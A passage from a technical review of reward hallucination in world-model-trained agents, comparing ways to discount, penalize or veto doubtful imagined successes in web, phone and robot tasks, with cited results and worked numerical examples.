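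This result may not contradict the test by Chae and colleagues, where GPT-4o made much better choices when given the true outcome of each action. That test measured agreement with one annotated action per step, and a better choice at one step doesn't guarantee a finished task. The desktop study used only Qwen models with at most 32 billion parameters, none of them trained to judge future screens. Nguyen and colleagues note that larger models or trained judges might make better use of the same screenshots. The sorting of failures also relies on one model's judgment.

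On 169 tasks in specialized scientific software, showing an agent with tutorials real screenshots from three steps ahead raised its success rate from 40.2% to 42.4%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The screenshots did help on some tasks, mainly when the tutorial had left out a step or an action's effect was obvious on the screen.

### Sending weak actions back

If all three proposed actions are bad, an agent that must choose among them will still act badly. *World-Model-Augmented Web Agents with Action Correction* (Shen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) presents WAC, a web agent that can propose new actions when the first ones score poorly. A world model describes the page that each action should produce. A judge answers fixed questions about that page, and its answers determine a score of 0 for failure, 0.5 for partial completion or 1 for completion. If any action reaches a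 set threshold, WAC executes the best one. Otherwise, the agent receives the judge's reasons and proposes new actions. After a maximum number of rounds, WAC executes the highest-scoring action it has found.

If the previews wrongly show that every action fails, this loop lets the agent propose again, so the extra rounds can recover from hallucinated failures. They don't protect against reward hallucination, because when a preview wrongly shows success, the score passes the threshold and WAC acts at once. Each new proposal is also another opportunity for a false success.

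The measured gains are small. On 233 tasks from VisualWebArena, a set of working test websites, WAC completed 24.5%. WebDreamer, an earlier method that previews actions but doesn't send them back, completed 22.7%, the same as an agent without previews. The difference is about four tasks. On 300 tasks on live websites, the agent without previews completed 12.7%, WebDreamer 14.7% and WAC 16.0%. WAC's lead over WebDreamer is again about four tasks. A language model judged which of the live-website tasks were complete, and its judgments matched people's 85% of the time.

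Shen and colleagues also measured the parts of WAC separately on 56 tasks. WebDreamer scored 1.8 points higher than the agent without previews. Adding the correction loop raised the score by another 1.8 points, and adding advice from the world model before the agent proposes actions raised it by a further 1.8. Each gain is equivalent to one task. With a different underlying model, GLM-4.5v, WebDreamer scored 12.5 points higher than the agent without previews on the same tasks, and WAC added another 3.6. Previews may therefore help some models considerably, but Shen and colleagues did not test the same judge without them.

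### Training on imagined phones

Xu and colleagues also used their rendered screens to train an agent in imagination. The agent, Qwen3-VL-8B, carried out phone tasks inside the world model, GPT-5.4 filtered the resulting runs, and the agent learned to imitate those that remained. Its accuracy on recorded tasks fell from 40.2% to 28.7%. Its success rate on live AndroidWorld tasks rose from 40.1% to 45.0%, then fell to 41.6% with further training on the same runs.

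Most of the fall came from clicking in the wrong place. After training, the agent's clicks clustered around the horizontal centre of the screen, because the world model simplified pages and moved their controls towards the middle. In one example, a settings page had a switch near the right edge, at horizontal position 919. The imagined page left out most of the settings, and the agent clicked at 501. In another, the imagined stopwatch had no "Lap" button, and its remaining controls had moved to the centre.

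A filter that checks only imagined screens can't detect this error. A click in the middle hits the imagined button, so the run looks successful, and the agent learns a click that would miss on a real phone. This is how reward hallucination works, although Xu and colleagues did not count how many of the runs they kept would have failed. They suggest that the agent improved on live tasks because imagined practice taught it to plan. That explanation fits the results but has not been tested directly.

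Che, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?*, give a reason for caution about such explanations. They studied a related kind of training in which a language model predicts what it will observe after an action and earns a reward when its prediction is close to the real observation. They compared this with training on mismatched observations from other moments and with rewards decided by a coin flip. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, when the agent could see a list of allowed actions.

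| Training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.75% | 11.48% | 56.20% |
| True observations | 57.00% | 37.30% | 83.94% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.25% | 34.55% | 83.21% |
| Coin-flip rewards | 52.75% | 30.41% | 87.23% |

Training on mismatched observations made the model much worse at predicting, but the model kept nearly all its improvement at acting. Even random rewards almost tripled the single-attempt success rate. Without the list of allowed actions, the model trained on true observations did worse than both others. On VisualWebArena, random rewards raised the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts by 14.3%.

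Part of the explanation is that the untrained model often failed to act. In ALFWorld, 63% of its steps produced no executable action, and training with any of the three rewards reduced this to below 20%. The trained models also compared more alternatives and repeated themselves less. These improvements came from the training process and didn't require correct information about the environment.

The rewards in this experiment were not predictions, so they were not reward hallucinations. But the results weaken the inference that an agent trained in imagination must have received mostly correct rewards if it improves on real tasks. The success of the robots trained by Sharma and colleagues is therefore weaker evidence that their rewards were correct than it first appears. The comparison by Ding and colleagues is a better test because only the world model changed. The same training produced a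 much weaker agent when the world model was less specialized.

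## Lowering the judge's confidence in doubtful predictions

A system can reduce confidence in a doubtful prediction in several ways. Xu and colleagues use an instruction to the judge. A system can also multiply the reward by a factor that falls as a prediction looks worse, or subtract a penalty that grows with the estimated error. All of these lower the score of a doubtful success, but they treat a doubtful failure differently:

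| Form | Doubtful success | Doubtful failure |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction, with signed scores | Falls towards zero | Rises towards zero |
| Multiplier, with rewards from 0 to 1 | Falls towards zero | Stays at zero |
| Subtracted penalty | Falls, possibly below zero | Falls below zero |

The last column matters because a doubtful failure may be a hallucinated failure, and a subtracted penalty lowers the good action's score even further.

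### An instruction to the judge

Suppose that the verdict sets the sign of the score and the confidence its size, as the phone study's published scores suggest, and that the judge scores three taps:

- The first tap would achieve nothing, but its preview falsely shows the finished task. It scores +0.9.
- The second tap would help, and its preview is accurate. It scores +0.6.
- The judge calls the third tap "invalid" because of what its preview shows. It scores −0.9.

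The judge then detects something odd in the first and third previews and lowers its confidence in both. The false success's score drops from +0.9 to +0.7, which is still higher than the accurate preview's +0.6, so the agent executes the same useless tap. The agent would choose differently only if the false success's score fell by more than a third.

The third tap rises from −0.9 to −0.3. If its preview was a hallucinated failure, the change is in the right direction, but the tap still ranks below anything with a positive score. If the tap really was bad, the change can do harm. For example, if the judge had rejected the other two taps with high confidence, at −0.5 and −0.6, the agent would execute the third tap because the judge's confidence in it was lowest.

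Part of the trouble is that zero is an arbitrary place to shrink towards. Let p be the probability that the preview is right, and let b be the score that the judge would give the action without a preview. If a wrong preview carries no information, a sensible score is roughly

p · J(ŝ) + (1 − p) · b

Shrinking towards zero assumes that b = 0, but a judge that can see the current screen can often make a better estimate. If the tap visibly misses the button, b might be −0.8. With p = 0.5, a preview score of 0.9 then becomes 0.05, whereas shrinking towards zero would leave 0.45. A judge could estimate b by scoring each action before it receives the preview.

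The instruction also relies on the judge to detect which of its predictions are doubtful. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study of how stable language-model judges' verdicts are, cites earlier evidence that the confidence models report is badly miscalibrated and too high. *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) likewise describes judges as overconfident. In that paper, a linear probe, which is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, gives better-calibrated estimates than stated confidence or repeated answers do.

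Better calibration of this sort mainly reduces judge error. Reducing evidence error requires a separate estimate of whether the preview is true. The signals that Tang and colleagues tested on phones were poor predictors of when to trust a preview.

Lowering a score also has no effect when the agent proposes only one action. On recorded tasks, Xu and colleagues found that the world model was effectively used for only 45% of the actions sampled from Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 90% for Gemini 3-Flash. Smaller agents tended to concentrate on a single action, which left the judge with fewer options.

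### A multiplier on the reward

*HaWMPO*, from September 2026, trains a robot policy inside a video world model, which generates eight frames for every eight actions. A reward model scores the frames for task completion, and a separate detector network estimates how unreliable they are, giving them a hallucination score between 0 and 1.

To train the detector, the developers ran the world model on recorded actions from both successful and failed robot runs. They then rated each eight-frame clip on four measures:

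- how similar its frames are to the real ones, according to the image-recognition model DINOv3
- how well the distances in the scene match
- how well the motion matches
- how good the images look, according to the quality model MUSIQ

They rescaled each of the four measures to run from 0 to 1, averaged them, and subtracted the average from 1, so a high value means a poor prediction. The detector learns to estimate this value from the generated frames, the actions, the current image and the first image of the rollout. It needs real future frames only for its training labels, so it can work during imagined practice, where there are none.

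The system then changes the reward R to

R̂ = (1 − αH)R

Here H is the clip's average hallucination score, and α sets the strength of the discount. At α = 0.3, no reward can lose more than 30%. If the file example had H = 0.9, its reward of 0.9 would fall to 0.66 at α = 0.3 and to 0.09 at α = 1.

The developers tested the detector on 50 clips from 50 simulated runs, covering ten tasks. People had marked 18 clips as hallucinated and 32 as sound. The detector reached an AUROC of 0.94, equivalent to correctly ordering 540 of the 576 possible pairs of a hallucinated and a sound clip. The 95% interval is wide, from 0.86 to 0.99, because there were so few clips. The measures of similarity, distance and motion scored between 0.89 and 0.91 on their own, but they require the real future frames.

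Image quality alone scored 0.31, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, so the hallucinated clips tended to look better than those without hallucinations. The sample was small, but this is direct evidence against treating a good-looking prediction as reliable. Image quality still makes up a quarter of the value that the detector learns to estimate.

People marked the clips for hallucination in general, not for false success. A clip's background can be badly distorted without affecting the reward, and a clip can look nearly perfect even though the cup is slightly outside the box. *HaWMPO* acknowledges that its hand-designed measures may miss some kinds of hallucination and calls their average a proxy.

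The policy tests used three groups of tasks from the LIBERO simulator. The starting policy was a version of OpenVLA that had seen one demonstration per task. The comparison methods are WMPO, which also trains policies in a video world model, and WoVR, here without the step that keeps updating its world model. The table gives success rates in percent after 200 training steps:

| Policy | Spatial | Object | Goal | Average |
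|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training in imagination | 61.5 | 36.3 | 48.2 | 48.7 |
| WMPO | 67.8 | 48.0 | 54.6 | 56.8 |
| WoVR, no discount | 69.2 | 49.6 | 64.0 | 60.9 |
| With the discount | 77.2 | 52.2 | 61.6 | 63.7 |

The two bottom rows are the most useful to compare. The WoVR figures are identical to those for the paper's own system without the detector, so the difference between the rows is the effect of the discount. The discount added 8.0 points on the spatial tasks and 2.6 on the object tasks, but subtracted 2.4 on the goal tasks. The spatial gain appeared at every checkpoint and was largest early on, at 11.6 points after 80 steps. On the object tasks, the effect ranged from −1.4 to +2.6 points. The tables include no margins of error, so only the spatial gain looks reliable.

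The paper reports the goal tasks inconsistently. One passage gives 66.2% at α = 1 and says the main table uses the best α for each group. But the main table shows 61.6%, and a later passage says α stayed at 0.3 throughout for fairness. With the higher figure, the average would be 65.2% instead of 63.7%. The lower figure is safer, because choosing α by its results on the test tasks would favour lucky runs, as in the optimizer's curse.

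*HaWMPO* says the goal tasks need a stronger discount because errors build up more in their rollouts. But success on these tasks fell from 64.0% without a discount to 61.6% at α = 0.3, before rising to 66.2% at α = 1. Chance differences between training runs could also produce this pattern. On the spatial and object tasks, a moderate α of 0.3 worked best, which the paper attributes to a stronger discount discarding useful practice.

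On a real G1 robot, the developers tested each policy 20 times on each of two tasks. With the discount, the robot put a tissue in a box 17 times and headphones on a stand 15 times. WoVR succeeded 16 and 13 times, and the starting policy 15 and 12. That is 32 successes out of 40 in total with the discount, compared with 29 for WoVR. A difference of three could easily be due to chance, and the paper calls these results preliminary.

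### How normalization can cancel the discount

The policy never learns from R̂ directly. The training method compares several rollouts of the same task and converts each reward into an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the actions in a rollout more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. The formula cancels any factor that scales every reward in the group. If four rollouts have rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0, the successes have an advantage of +0.87 and the failures −0.87. If the detector cuts the rewards of both successes by the same factor, the average and the standard deviation shrink by that factor too, so the advantages don't change.

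The discount therefore has an effect only when the successes have different hallucination scores, such as H = 0.1 for one and H = 0.9 for the other. The scores of the failures don't matter, since their reward is already zero.

| Discount | Sound success: reward, advantage | Doubtful success: reward, advantage | Each failure: reward, advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00, +0.87 | 1.00, +0.87 | 0, −0.87 |
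| α = 0.3 | 0.97, +1.09 | 0.73, +0.61 | 0, −0.85 |
| α = 1 | 0.90, +1.49 | 0.10, −0.34 | 0, −0.57 |

At α = 0.3, training still reinforces the doubtful success, about 70% as strongly as before. At α = 1, training makes the doubtful success less likely, though it discourages the plain failures more strongly. The effect switches from reinforcing to discouraging at α ≈ 0.77, where the reward for the doubtful success drops below a third of the reward for the sound one, and so below the group's average.

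The discount has no effect when the false success is the only success in its group. In a group of four, the false success gets an advantage of +1.5 whether its reward is 1 or 0.1, because the other rewards are all zero. In a group of eight, the number of parallel rollouts in *HaWMPO*, the advantage is +2.47. A lone success is most common early in training or on hard tasks, which is also when a reported success is most likely to be false.

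These figures assume one reward per rollout and a reward of zero for failure. *HaWMPO* calculates an advantage for each group of eight actions, so the cancellation applies separately at each point in the rollout. The cancellation would be less complete if the reward model gave failures small positive scores. A developer could avoid it by normalizing the original rewards and then discounting the resulting advantages.

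### A subtracted penalty

The theory behind a subtracted penalty comes from Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*. They studied offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and cannot try anything in the real environment. Nothing corrects a false prediction in this setting, so they changed the reward for taking action a in state s to

r(s, a) − λu(s, a)

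Here u estimates the error in the world model's prediction, and λ sets how much reward each unit of estimated error costs. Under certain conditions, the penalty ensures that a policy cannot look better in imagination than it really is. The argument has three steps:

1. Compare a policy's total reward in the world model with its total in reality. If both use the same reward function, the difference comes from steps where the predicted next state is worth more or less than the true one.
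2. Suppose that u is never smaller than the distance between the predicted and true distributions of next states. Suppose also that each unit of distance can change the value of what follows by at most c. The error from one step is then at most γcu, where γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, that makes later rewards count for less.
3. Set λ = γc and subtract λu at every step. The penalty now covers the largest possible error, so the penalized total cannot exceed the policy's true total.

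If these conditions hold, reward hallucination can't make a policy's penalized total higher than its true total. The protection has a price, because the penalty also lowers the scores of good policies. Let η(π) be the true total reward of a policy π, and let ε(π) be the total of u along its imagined rollouts, with later steps counting for less. The policy π̂ that maximizes the penalized reward then satisfies

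η(π̂) ≥ η(π) − 2λε(π) for every policy π

The factor of two appears because the world model may underestimate π's return by as much as λε(π), and the penalty subtracts the same amount again. So the learned policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where the world model is accurate. The guarantee is weak when the comparison is with a better policy that passes through uncertain states.

The proof assumes that u is at least as large as the true error for every state and action, and that the reward function is known, which rules out judge error. Yu and colleagues note that when a model also predicts the reward, u has to cover errors in both the reward and the next state. A system with a learned judge therefore needs an estimate of the judge's error as well as the world model's.

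The λ from the theory can also be very large. If the reward per step is at most 1 and γ = 0.99, one version of the bound gives λ = 99. An error of 0.01 in the predicted distribution then reduces the reward by 0.99, almost the entire maximum for a step.

In practice, Yu and colleagues train several world models, each of which predicts a spread along with the next state. They tune λ and use the largest of these spreads as u. They say this estimate "lacks theoretical guarantees" but is accurate enough to work well. They tested the method on 12 standard datasets of simulated movement. Its average score was higher than that of MBPO, the method it modifies, on 11 of them, though results often varied widely between runs. On the remaining dataset, for a hopping robot, the penalized version scored 23.7 and MBPO scored 56.0.

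The clearest gain came on a task unlike the recordings, which showed a simulated four-legged "ant" running straight ahead. The new task was to run at an angle of 30 degrees. MBPO scored 14, while the penalized version scored 2,531, above the best recorded run's 2,312. The penalty doesn't forbid unfamiliar states, so the policy could still depart from the recorded behaviour when the expected reward was worth the risk.

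### Disagreement between predictors

Many later methods estimate u from an ensemble, a group of models trained for the same task. The models should agree where the recordings determine the answer, but their predictions diverge where there is little data, because each model extrapolates differently.

*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied this to ANYmal D, a four-legged robot. Five small networks predict the robot's next joint positions, speeds and other measurements, and the penalty grows with the networks' disagreement. The system has no learned judge. A fixed formula calculates the reward from these predictions, mainly from how well the robot follows a commanded speed.

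The result depended strongly on λ. At 0.5 or below, policies earned high rewards in imagination but failed on the test dynamics, where the robot often collided with things or couldn't walk. At 2.0 or above, the robot stood still or barely moved. A value of 1.0 gave steady progress in imagination and good results in the test. Li and colleagues also trained a walking policy entirely on recordings from the real robot and demonstrated it on the hardware.

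*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) repeated this training with its own world model. As λ rose, the gap between imagined and simulated reward shrank, but the imagined reward fell too. A small gap is therefore not enough reason to choose a value of λ. A robot that stands still may also have a very small gap, since a world model can easily predict no movement.

In *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*, Singh (2026) used the code and trained model released by Li and colleagues to test whether the disagreement measures the error. Disagreement ordered predictions by error well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over rollouts of 100 steps, and did so better than counting the steps since the start.

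The disagreement was much smaller than the error. If the two had matched, about 68% of errors would have been within one standard deviation, but only 16% were after one step and 4.6% after 100. To reach 68%, Singh had to multiply the disagreement by 6.6 for one step and by 31 for 100 steps.

The shortfall at one step breaks the theory's condition, which requires u to cover the error of a single new prediction at each step. The growing gap over 100 steps does not by itself break it. A larger λ could make up for the shortfall if the disagreement were too small by the same factor everywhere, but when Singh rescaled the disagreement to cover the typical error, unusually large errors were still too common. At 100 steps, 84% of errors lay within two standard deviations, instead of the expected 95%. Training in imagination is especially likely to find and exploit those large errors.

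Singh traces part of the problem to the design of the ensemble. The five predictors share the network that summarizes the robot's recent history, so 89% of their parameters are identical. If that network loses a piece of information, none of the five can take it into account. Training five complete models separately helped, but their squared error at one step was still 2.6 times what their disagreement implied, compared with 7.6 times for ensembles with a shared network. Both figures come from only four stretches of recording. Singh studied one robot with one gait and trained no policy, so the effect of these errors on a policy remains unknown.

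A correct ranking is enough for some purposes, such as setting aside the most doubtful tenth of all predictions. A penalty must also be the right size, because the system subtracts it from a reward. If λu is 0.05 for a false success that needs a reduction of 1, the agent will still choose the false success even if the ranking is perfect.

Disagreement can also be used as a bonus. In *Perceiving the Knowledge Boundary*, Liu, Peng and colleagues add it to the reward during exploration, so that the agent visits places where its world model's predictions are uncertain. This makes sense because the agent also acts in the real environment (driving simulators and games, in their tests), and the results are used to correct the world model. Without any contact with the real environment, the bonus would reward the agent for seeking out false predictions. They still discard imagined rollouts with persistently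 high disagreement before updating the policy.

### Confident errors

None of these methods can catch a confident error, because they all need some sign that a prediction may be false. Suppose five world models have learned from the same phone recordings, in which people nearly always hit the right button. The agent's tap lands just beside the button, but all five models predict that the file will move. Their disagreement is close to zero, and so is the penalty. The predicted screen also looks normal, so the judge's confidence doesn't drop and the score stays at 0.9.

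Ensembles of judges have the same weakness. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a paper on ranking groups of items, averages the scores of several reward models and subtracts a penalty for disagreement. Each model trains on a different part of the data, but according to the paper, "bias shared by all ensemble members remains uncorrected". Repeated predictions from a single world model also fail to expose a mistake that the model makes every time.

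*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives conditions under which disagreement cannot fall to zero outside the training data. The disagreement covers the reward as well as the next state. But it may still be much smaller than the error, as in Singh's measurements. The missed tap also may not count as outside the data, since the app, screen and button are all familiar and only the position of the tap is slightly off.

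Training can also shift from errors that the system detects to errors that it misses. Consider again the agent that imitates its imagined successes, now with three actions. Action A succeeds half the time, and the world model predicts this correctly. Actions B and C never succeed, but the world model always shows them succeeding. The detector recognizes the false successes of B and cuts their reward to 0.4. It misses those of C, which keep a reward of 1. If the agent imitates each rollout in proportion to its discounted reward, the shares change as follows:

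| Rounds of training | Action A | Action B, detected | Action C, missed | Real success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 45% |
| 5 | 36% | 1% | 64% | 18% |
| 10 | 2% | under 1% | 98% | 1% |

The discount eliminates B because a reward of 0.4 is less than the 0.5 that A earns on average. At α = 0.3, it would not have eliminated B, whose reward would have been at least 0.7. But removing B hardly helps the agent, because C takes over. After ten rounds, real success is 0.9% with the discount, and would have been about 0.4% without it.

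## Ruling doubtful predictions invalid

A discounted false success can still score highest, as in the earlier example of three taps. An invalidity rule instead gives no reward to a prediction that fails the rule's test, however much progress the prediction shows.

### What the rule tests and what happens on failure

Some rules check the prediction itself, for example whether an object moved before the robot touched it. Others check whether the world model had enough data on similar states and actions, regardless of the predicted outcome. A system can also repeat the prediction and see whether the judge's verdict changes.

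In *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026), the system skips the judge and sets the success reward to zero if no frame of an agent's attempt looks enough like an example of success. This works for the agent's actual attempts, but it would do little against reward hallucination, because a falsely predicted success looks like a real one.

The consequences of failing also differ:

- The prediction earns zero, like an ordinary failure.
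- The rollout ends, and the agent earns nothing more from it.
- The rollout ends with a low fixed reward, which makes failing the test worse than almost anything else.
- The system leaves the rollout out of training, so the agent learns nothing from it.

Ending a rollout at zero reward can teach the agent to seek out predictions that fail the test. If the agent loses one point per step until it finishes the task, for example, ending at zero spares it all the later losses. A large negative reward avoids this problem. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends the rollout at zero, while *Uncertainty-driven Trajectory Truncation for Data Augmentation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) adds a penalty. The second method also sums the uncertainty over all steps, so a rollout can end even if no single step is very uncertain.

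When training normalizes rewards within a group of rollouts, the normalization cancels any discount on a lone false success. A veto sets that success's reward to zero, so all the rewards in the group are equal and training reinforces none of the rollouts.

The choice between giving a doubtful success zero reward and leaving the rollout out matters when the group also contains a sound success. Suppose a group has one sound success, one doubtful success and two failures. If the doubtful success earns zero, its advantage is −0.5, the same as for the failures, and training discourages its actions. If the system leaves it out, its advantage is 0. If the doubtful success was in fact real, giving it zero reward teaches the agent to avoid a good action, while leaving it out only wastes a rollout.

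### MOReL and its halt state

The theory goes back to Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*. They studied offline reinforcement learning, as Yu and colleagues did at about the same time with their subtracted penalty. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a world model on the recordings.
2. Build a detector that sorts every combination of a state s and an action a into "known" or "unknown". A combination is known only if the predicted distribution of next states is guaranteed to be within a distance α of the true one. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.
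3. Add an artificial state called HALT. Every unknown combination leads there, the agent can never leave, and each step in it earns −κ.
4. Train the policy in this altered world model.

The detector uses only the state and the action. If the combination is unknown, the predicted screen gets no reward, even if it shows the file in its new folder.

Let J(π) be the true expected total reward of a policy π, with later rewards counting for less, and let Jₚ(π) be its total in the altered model. Rewards per step lie between −R and R, and κ = R. If the distribution of starting states is known, then

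Jₚ(π) ≤ J(π) + 2γRα/(1 − γ)²

Jₚ(π) ≥ J(π) − 2γRα/(1 − γ)² − [2R/(1 − γ)] · E[γᵀ]

Here γ is the discount factor, and T is the number of steps before the policy first takes an unknown action in the real environment. The first line limits how much the altered model can overrate a policy. The world model is nearly right on known combinations, and the agent gets the worst possible reward on unknown ones, so it can't gain from a false prediction there. The second line limits how much the altered model can underrate a policy, and this limit is high for a policy that soon needs an unknown action.

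The limit is useful only if α is tiny. With R = 1 and γ = 0.99, total rewards lie between −100 and 100. If α is 0.01, the altered model can overrate a policy by up to 198 points, nearly the full 200-point range. If α is 0.0001, it can overrate a policy by up to 1.98 points. Not counting the term with α, a policy that first takes an unknown action after 100 steps may lose up to 73 points, and one that does so after 500 steps may lose up to about 1.3.

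Kidambi and colleagues also prove that when the best policy needs actions that the recordings lack, any method that learns only from the recordings must, in the worst case, lose nearly as much as theirs. A better rule cannot make up for the missing data in that case.

The guarantee depends entirely on the detector, and nobody can build the detector as defined because the true distribution is unknown. Kidambi and colleagues instead train four world models and measure the largest distance between any two of their predictions. They mark a combination as unknown if this distance exceeds a tuned threshold. They therefore still treat a combination as known when all four models confidently make the same error about it.

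A threshold only requires the disagreement to rank predictions in the right order, while a subtracted penalty also requires it to be the right size. The mismatch in scale that Singh found would therefore matter less here. *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compared several measures of uncertainty during a rollout of a simulated hopping robot, and the variance across an ensemble followed the true error most closely.

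Kidambi and colleagues tested their method on four simulated robots, using five datasets for each, and it scored best in 12 of the 20 combinations. Without the halt state, performance on three of the robots could fall quickly after a few hundred training steps. With it, performance rose almost steadily, and the imagined total reward never substantially exceeded the true total.

On a second set of 12 datasets, *MOReL* averaged 64.4 and the penalty method of Yu and colleagues averaged 36.6, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 100. On the hopping-robot dataset where the penalty had done worse than no penalty, *MOReL* scored 108.7 and the penalty method 23.7. The penalty method did better on all four datasets for another robot, HalfCheetah. The two methods also train their policies differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of ruling doubtful predictions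 invalid.

The guarantee for *MOReL*, like the penalty's, assumes a known reward function. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a guarantee for a variant that also learns the reward.

### A judge that looks for physical contact

With video models, a judge can apply the test by checking how the robot reached the goal. In *Masked Visual Actions for Unified World Modeling*, Alzayer, Huang and colleagues (2026) give their judge detailed instructions for this. Their world model receives a video that shows only the robot's planned movement and fills in the rest of the scene. For each task, a policy proposes ten action sequences, the world model turns each into a video, and Gemini 3.1 Pro judges the videos. It receives all 81 frames of each, whereas WorldGym's judge received three.

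World-Gymnast told its judge that the video might contain artifacts. Here the prompt names three artifacts that must not count as success:

- Ghost contact: the object moves while the gripper is only near it or barely grazes it.
- Coasting: the object keeps moving towards the goal after the gripper has let go or stopped.
- Jumps: the goal state appears after a sudden break in the video.

The judge returns its answers in a fixed order:

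1. Whether the robot caused the outcome, and how. The options include pushing, grasping, teleporting and moving without a cause.
2. Whether the task succeeded, with a confidence.
3. Whether the gripper touched the target object.
4. How realistic the physics looks, from 1 to 5, with a list of problems.
5. A short summary.

The judge states the cause before the verdict so that it has to describe what happened before it can reason backwards from the final frame. The prompt allows a success only if the final state is right, the robot caused it, and the robot was still in contact when the object reached the goal. This definition of success also serves as an invalidity rule. It would reject a prediction in which the cup jumps into a closed gripper, but not one in which the grasp is sound and the handle flickers.

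The step that picks a video is weaker. It ranks the ten videos by success first, then realism, confidence and contact, with the original order as the final tiebreak. A video marked as a success with a realism of 1 ranks above a failure with a realism of 5. The ranking also doesn't check that the judge's answers agree, so if the judge contradicted its instructions and marked a video as a success without contact, that video would still rank above every failure. If all ten videos fail, the system executes the most realistic failure.

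A true veto would exclude a video before ranking, for example if its realism score is below 3 or it shows no contact. It would also need a fallback in case every video is excluded, such as asking for new proposals or doing nothing.

Alzayer and colleagues report that the success rate rose as the judge compared more candidates. They don't compare the protocol with a simpler prompt, so the contribution of the three checks is unknown. They also report a correlation of 0.982 between imagined success rates and those in RoboCasa, a conventional simulator. The main text describes people scoring the videos by hand, but the appendix describes the evaluation as fully automated, so the correlation is weak evidence about the judge.

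The human scorers counted apparent progress without contact as a failure, yet the imagined success rates were still consistently higher than the simulator's. Imagined progress was also somewhat too high for recorded actions from four tasks on a real robot. Either the scorers missed some violations, or many of the false successes contained no violations.

Finding violations is hard for a judge that sees only frames. In *RoboProbe*, Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) collected 761 generated robot videos in which people had marked five kinds of violation, such as motion without contact and objects passing through surfaces. Gemini 4 Argon detected the violations from frames with an average AUROC of 0.828 and had the most trouble with brief geometric errors.

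RoboProbe, the paper's own system, reached 0.894 by measuring the scene first. To check for contact, it tracks the object's outline to find when the object starts to move, has a vision-language model inspect close-ups of the gripper, and checks that plausible contact came before the motion. A second agent reviews this evidence and may abstain if the system can't recover valid measurements. An invalidity rule then has to count the prediction as either failed or passed, and the safer choice depends on how much harm a false success would do.

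*WorldPhy* (2026) also shows the difficulty. Its judge, trained to assess physical plausibility, had a correlation of 0.62 with human scores, compared with 0.43 for the best earlier reward model.

Physical checks also don't correct all of the judge's mistakes. *RoboWorld* (2026) shows videos in which the scene hardly changed but the judge rated success 4 or 5 out of 5. A lack of movement doesn't break any physical law, so a physical check wouldn't catch this mistake.

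### Four cases

Suppose a prediction shows success and the judge would reward it. Whether the prediction looks sound and whether the action makes real progress are separate questions:

| Prediction | Action in reality | Discount | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks sound | Makes progress | Leaves the reward almost unchanged, which is right | Leaves the full reward, which is right |
| Looks sound | Makes no progress | Leaves the undeserved reward almost unchanged | Leaves the full undeserved reward |
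| Looks unsound | Makes progress | Gives a good action too little | Gives a good action nothing |
| Looks unsound | Makes no progress | Shrinks the undeserved reward, which may still win | Removes the undeserved reward |

The two methods differ only when the prediction looks unsound. In that case, the veto is better if the action is useless and worse if the action is good. Neither method catches a prediction that is plausible but false. In the terms of Alrasheed and colleagues, checking how a prediction looks can catch many unreachable states but few incorrect action outcomes. The moved file would pass this check, as would the dialog box that wrongly stayed open in the phone study.

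That dialog box was a hallucinated failure, which a veto could not have corrected, because a veto only removes rewards. It cannot restore the reward of a good action whose prediction shows no progress.

### An invented example with 100 actions

In this invented example, an agent tries 100 actions, 30 of which would make real progress. The world model predicts success for 24 of these 30 and for 14 of the other 70, and the judge rewards every predicted success. An invalidity rule then removes eight of the false successes because they are visibly impossible, and three of the true ones because they contain visual artifacts.

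| | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| True successes rewarded | 24 | 21 |
| False successes rewarded | 14 | 6 |
| Precision (share of rewards that are deserved) | 63% | 78% |
| Recall (share of good actions that get a reward) | 80% | 70% |

The six remaining false successes are plausible, so a stricter test of appearance won't remove them. Even a test that removed all eight impossible successes and no true ones would raise precision only to 80%.

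The rule prevents eight false rewards and loses three deserved ones, so it is worthwhile if a false reward does more than three-eighths as much harm as a deserved one does good. That is surely true when an agent is about to confirm a payment, but it may not be when the agent can undo a mistake by pressing "Back".

The result also depends on how good the agent is. If only five of the 100 actions would make progress and the error rates stay the same, the rule raises precision from 17% to 30%, so more than two-thirds of the rewards are still false.

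The errors the rule misses matter more when choosing the best of several candidates. If ten candidates would all fail and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one is wrongly accepted as a success is 89% without the rule and 59% with it. Any false success that wins under the rule is one that looked plausible.

### Repeating the prediction

A rule can catch some errors that look plausible if it tests something other than appearance. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, train robot policies in a video model that starts each prediction from random noise. When the judge marks a rollout as a success, the system runs the same actions again with fresh noise. If the judge marks the second video as a failure, the system excludes the rollout from training.

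Requiring two predicted successes in a row works when false successes are partly due to chance. Suppose the video model predicts success 20% of the time for a useless action and 90% of the time for a good one. The rule lowers these rates to 4% and 81%. If the agent tries both actions equally often, the false share of its rewards falls from 18% to 5%. But if the model always predicts success for the useless action, the rule doesn't remove any of the false rewards.

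The paper tests the rule on LIBERO with everything else unchanged. One world model had no data from the test tasks, and the other had also trained on ten demonstrations for each group of tasks. The table gives the trained policies' success rates in percent, in the simulator:

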